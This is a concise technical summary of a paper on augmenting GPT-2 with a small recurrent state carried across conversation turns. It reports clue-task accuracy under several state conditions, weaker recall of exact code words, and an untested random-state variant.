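*Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (Haq, 2026) adds a state of 64 numbers to GPT-2 without changing its weights. After each turn of a conversation, GPT-2 encodes that turn alone, and a small recurrent network combines the encoding with the old state. Another network uses the new state to adjust how GPT-2 processes the next turn. In the best-performing version of comparable size, the state controls the strength of small learned corrections to the attention weights.

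GPT-2 can read only the current turn, so the state is its only record of earlier turns. In the main task, a hidden code is 44, 19, 93 or 90, and the first three turns give clues. For example, "greater than 40" rules out 19, "even" rules out 93, and "greater than 58" leaves 90. GPT-2 must give the code in the fourth turn.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| State carried normally | 89.1% |
| State reset to zero before the question | 31.2% |
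| State from another conversation | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned with all the clues readable | 88.0% |
| Always naming the most common code | 34.4% |

This is clear evidence that the model uses the carried state, since the clues can affect the answer only through it. The recurrent network also computes each state from the previous one by design. It is less clear what the state contains after each clue. The order of the clues doesn't matter, so the network could accumulate them and GPT-2 could work out the code at the end, much as a transformer can compute parity by counting. Haq didn't test whether the state can replace an old fact with a new one, which tracking a moving object would require.

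The state preserves exact words poorly. When a user gave a code word that hadn't occurred in training and then asked for it, the three main versions ranked the right word first among 64 candidates 37% to 45% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing, but they wrote it at most 2.6% of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-2 that could read the earlier turn was right every time. Training used only 256 code words, so the gap might shrink with more code words.

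Haq also describes a version that picks each new state partly at random, but didn't test it. In this version, two conversations with identical text could have different states. If the software kept the chosen state from turn to turn, the model could in principle hold a secret word in Hangman without writing it down, which an ordinary transformer can't do.
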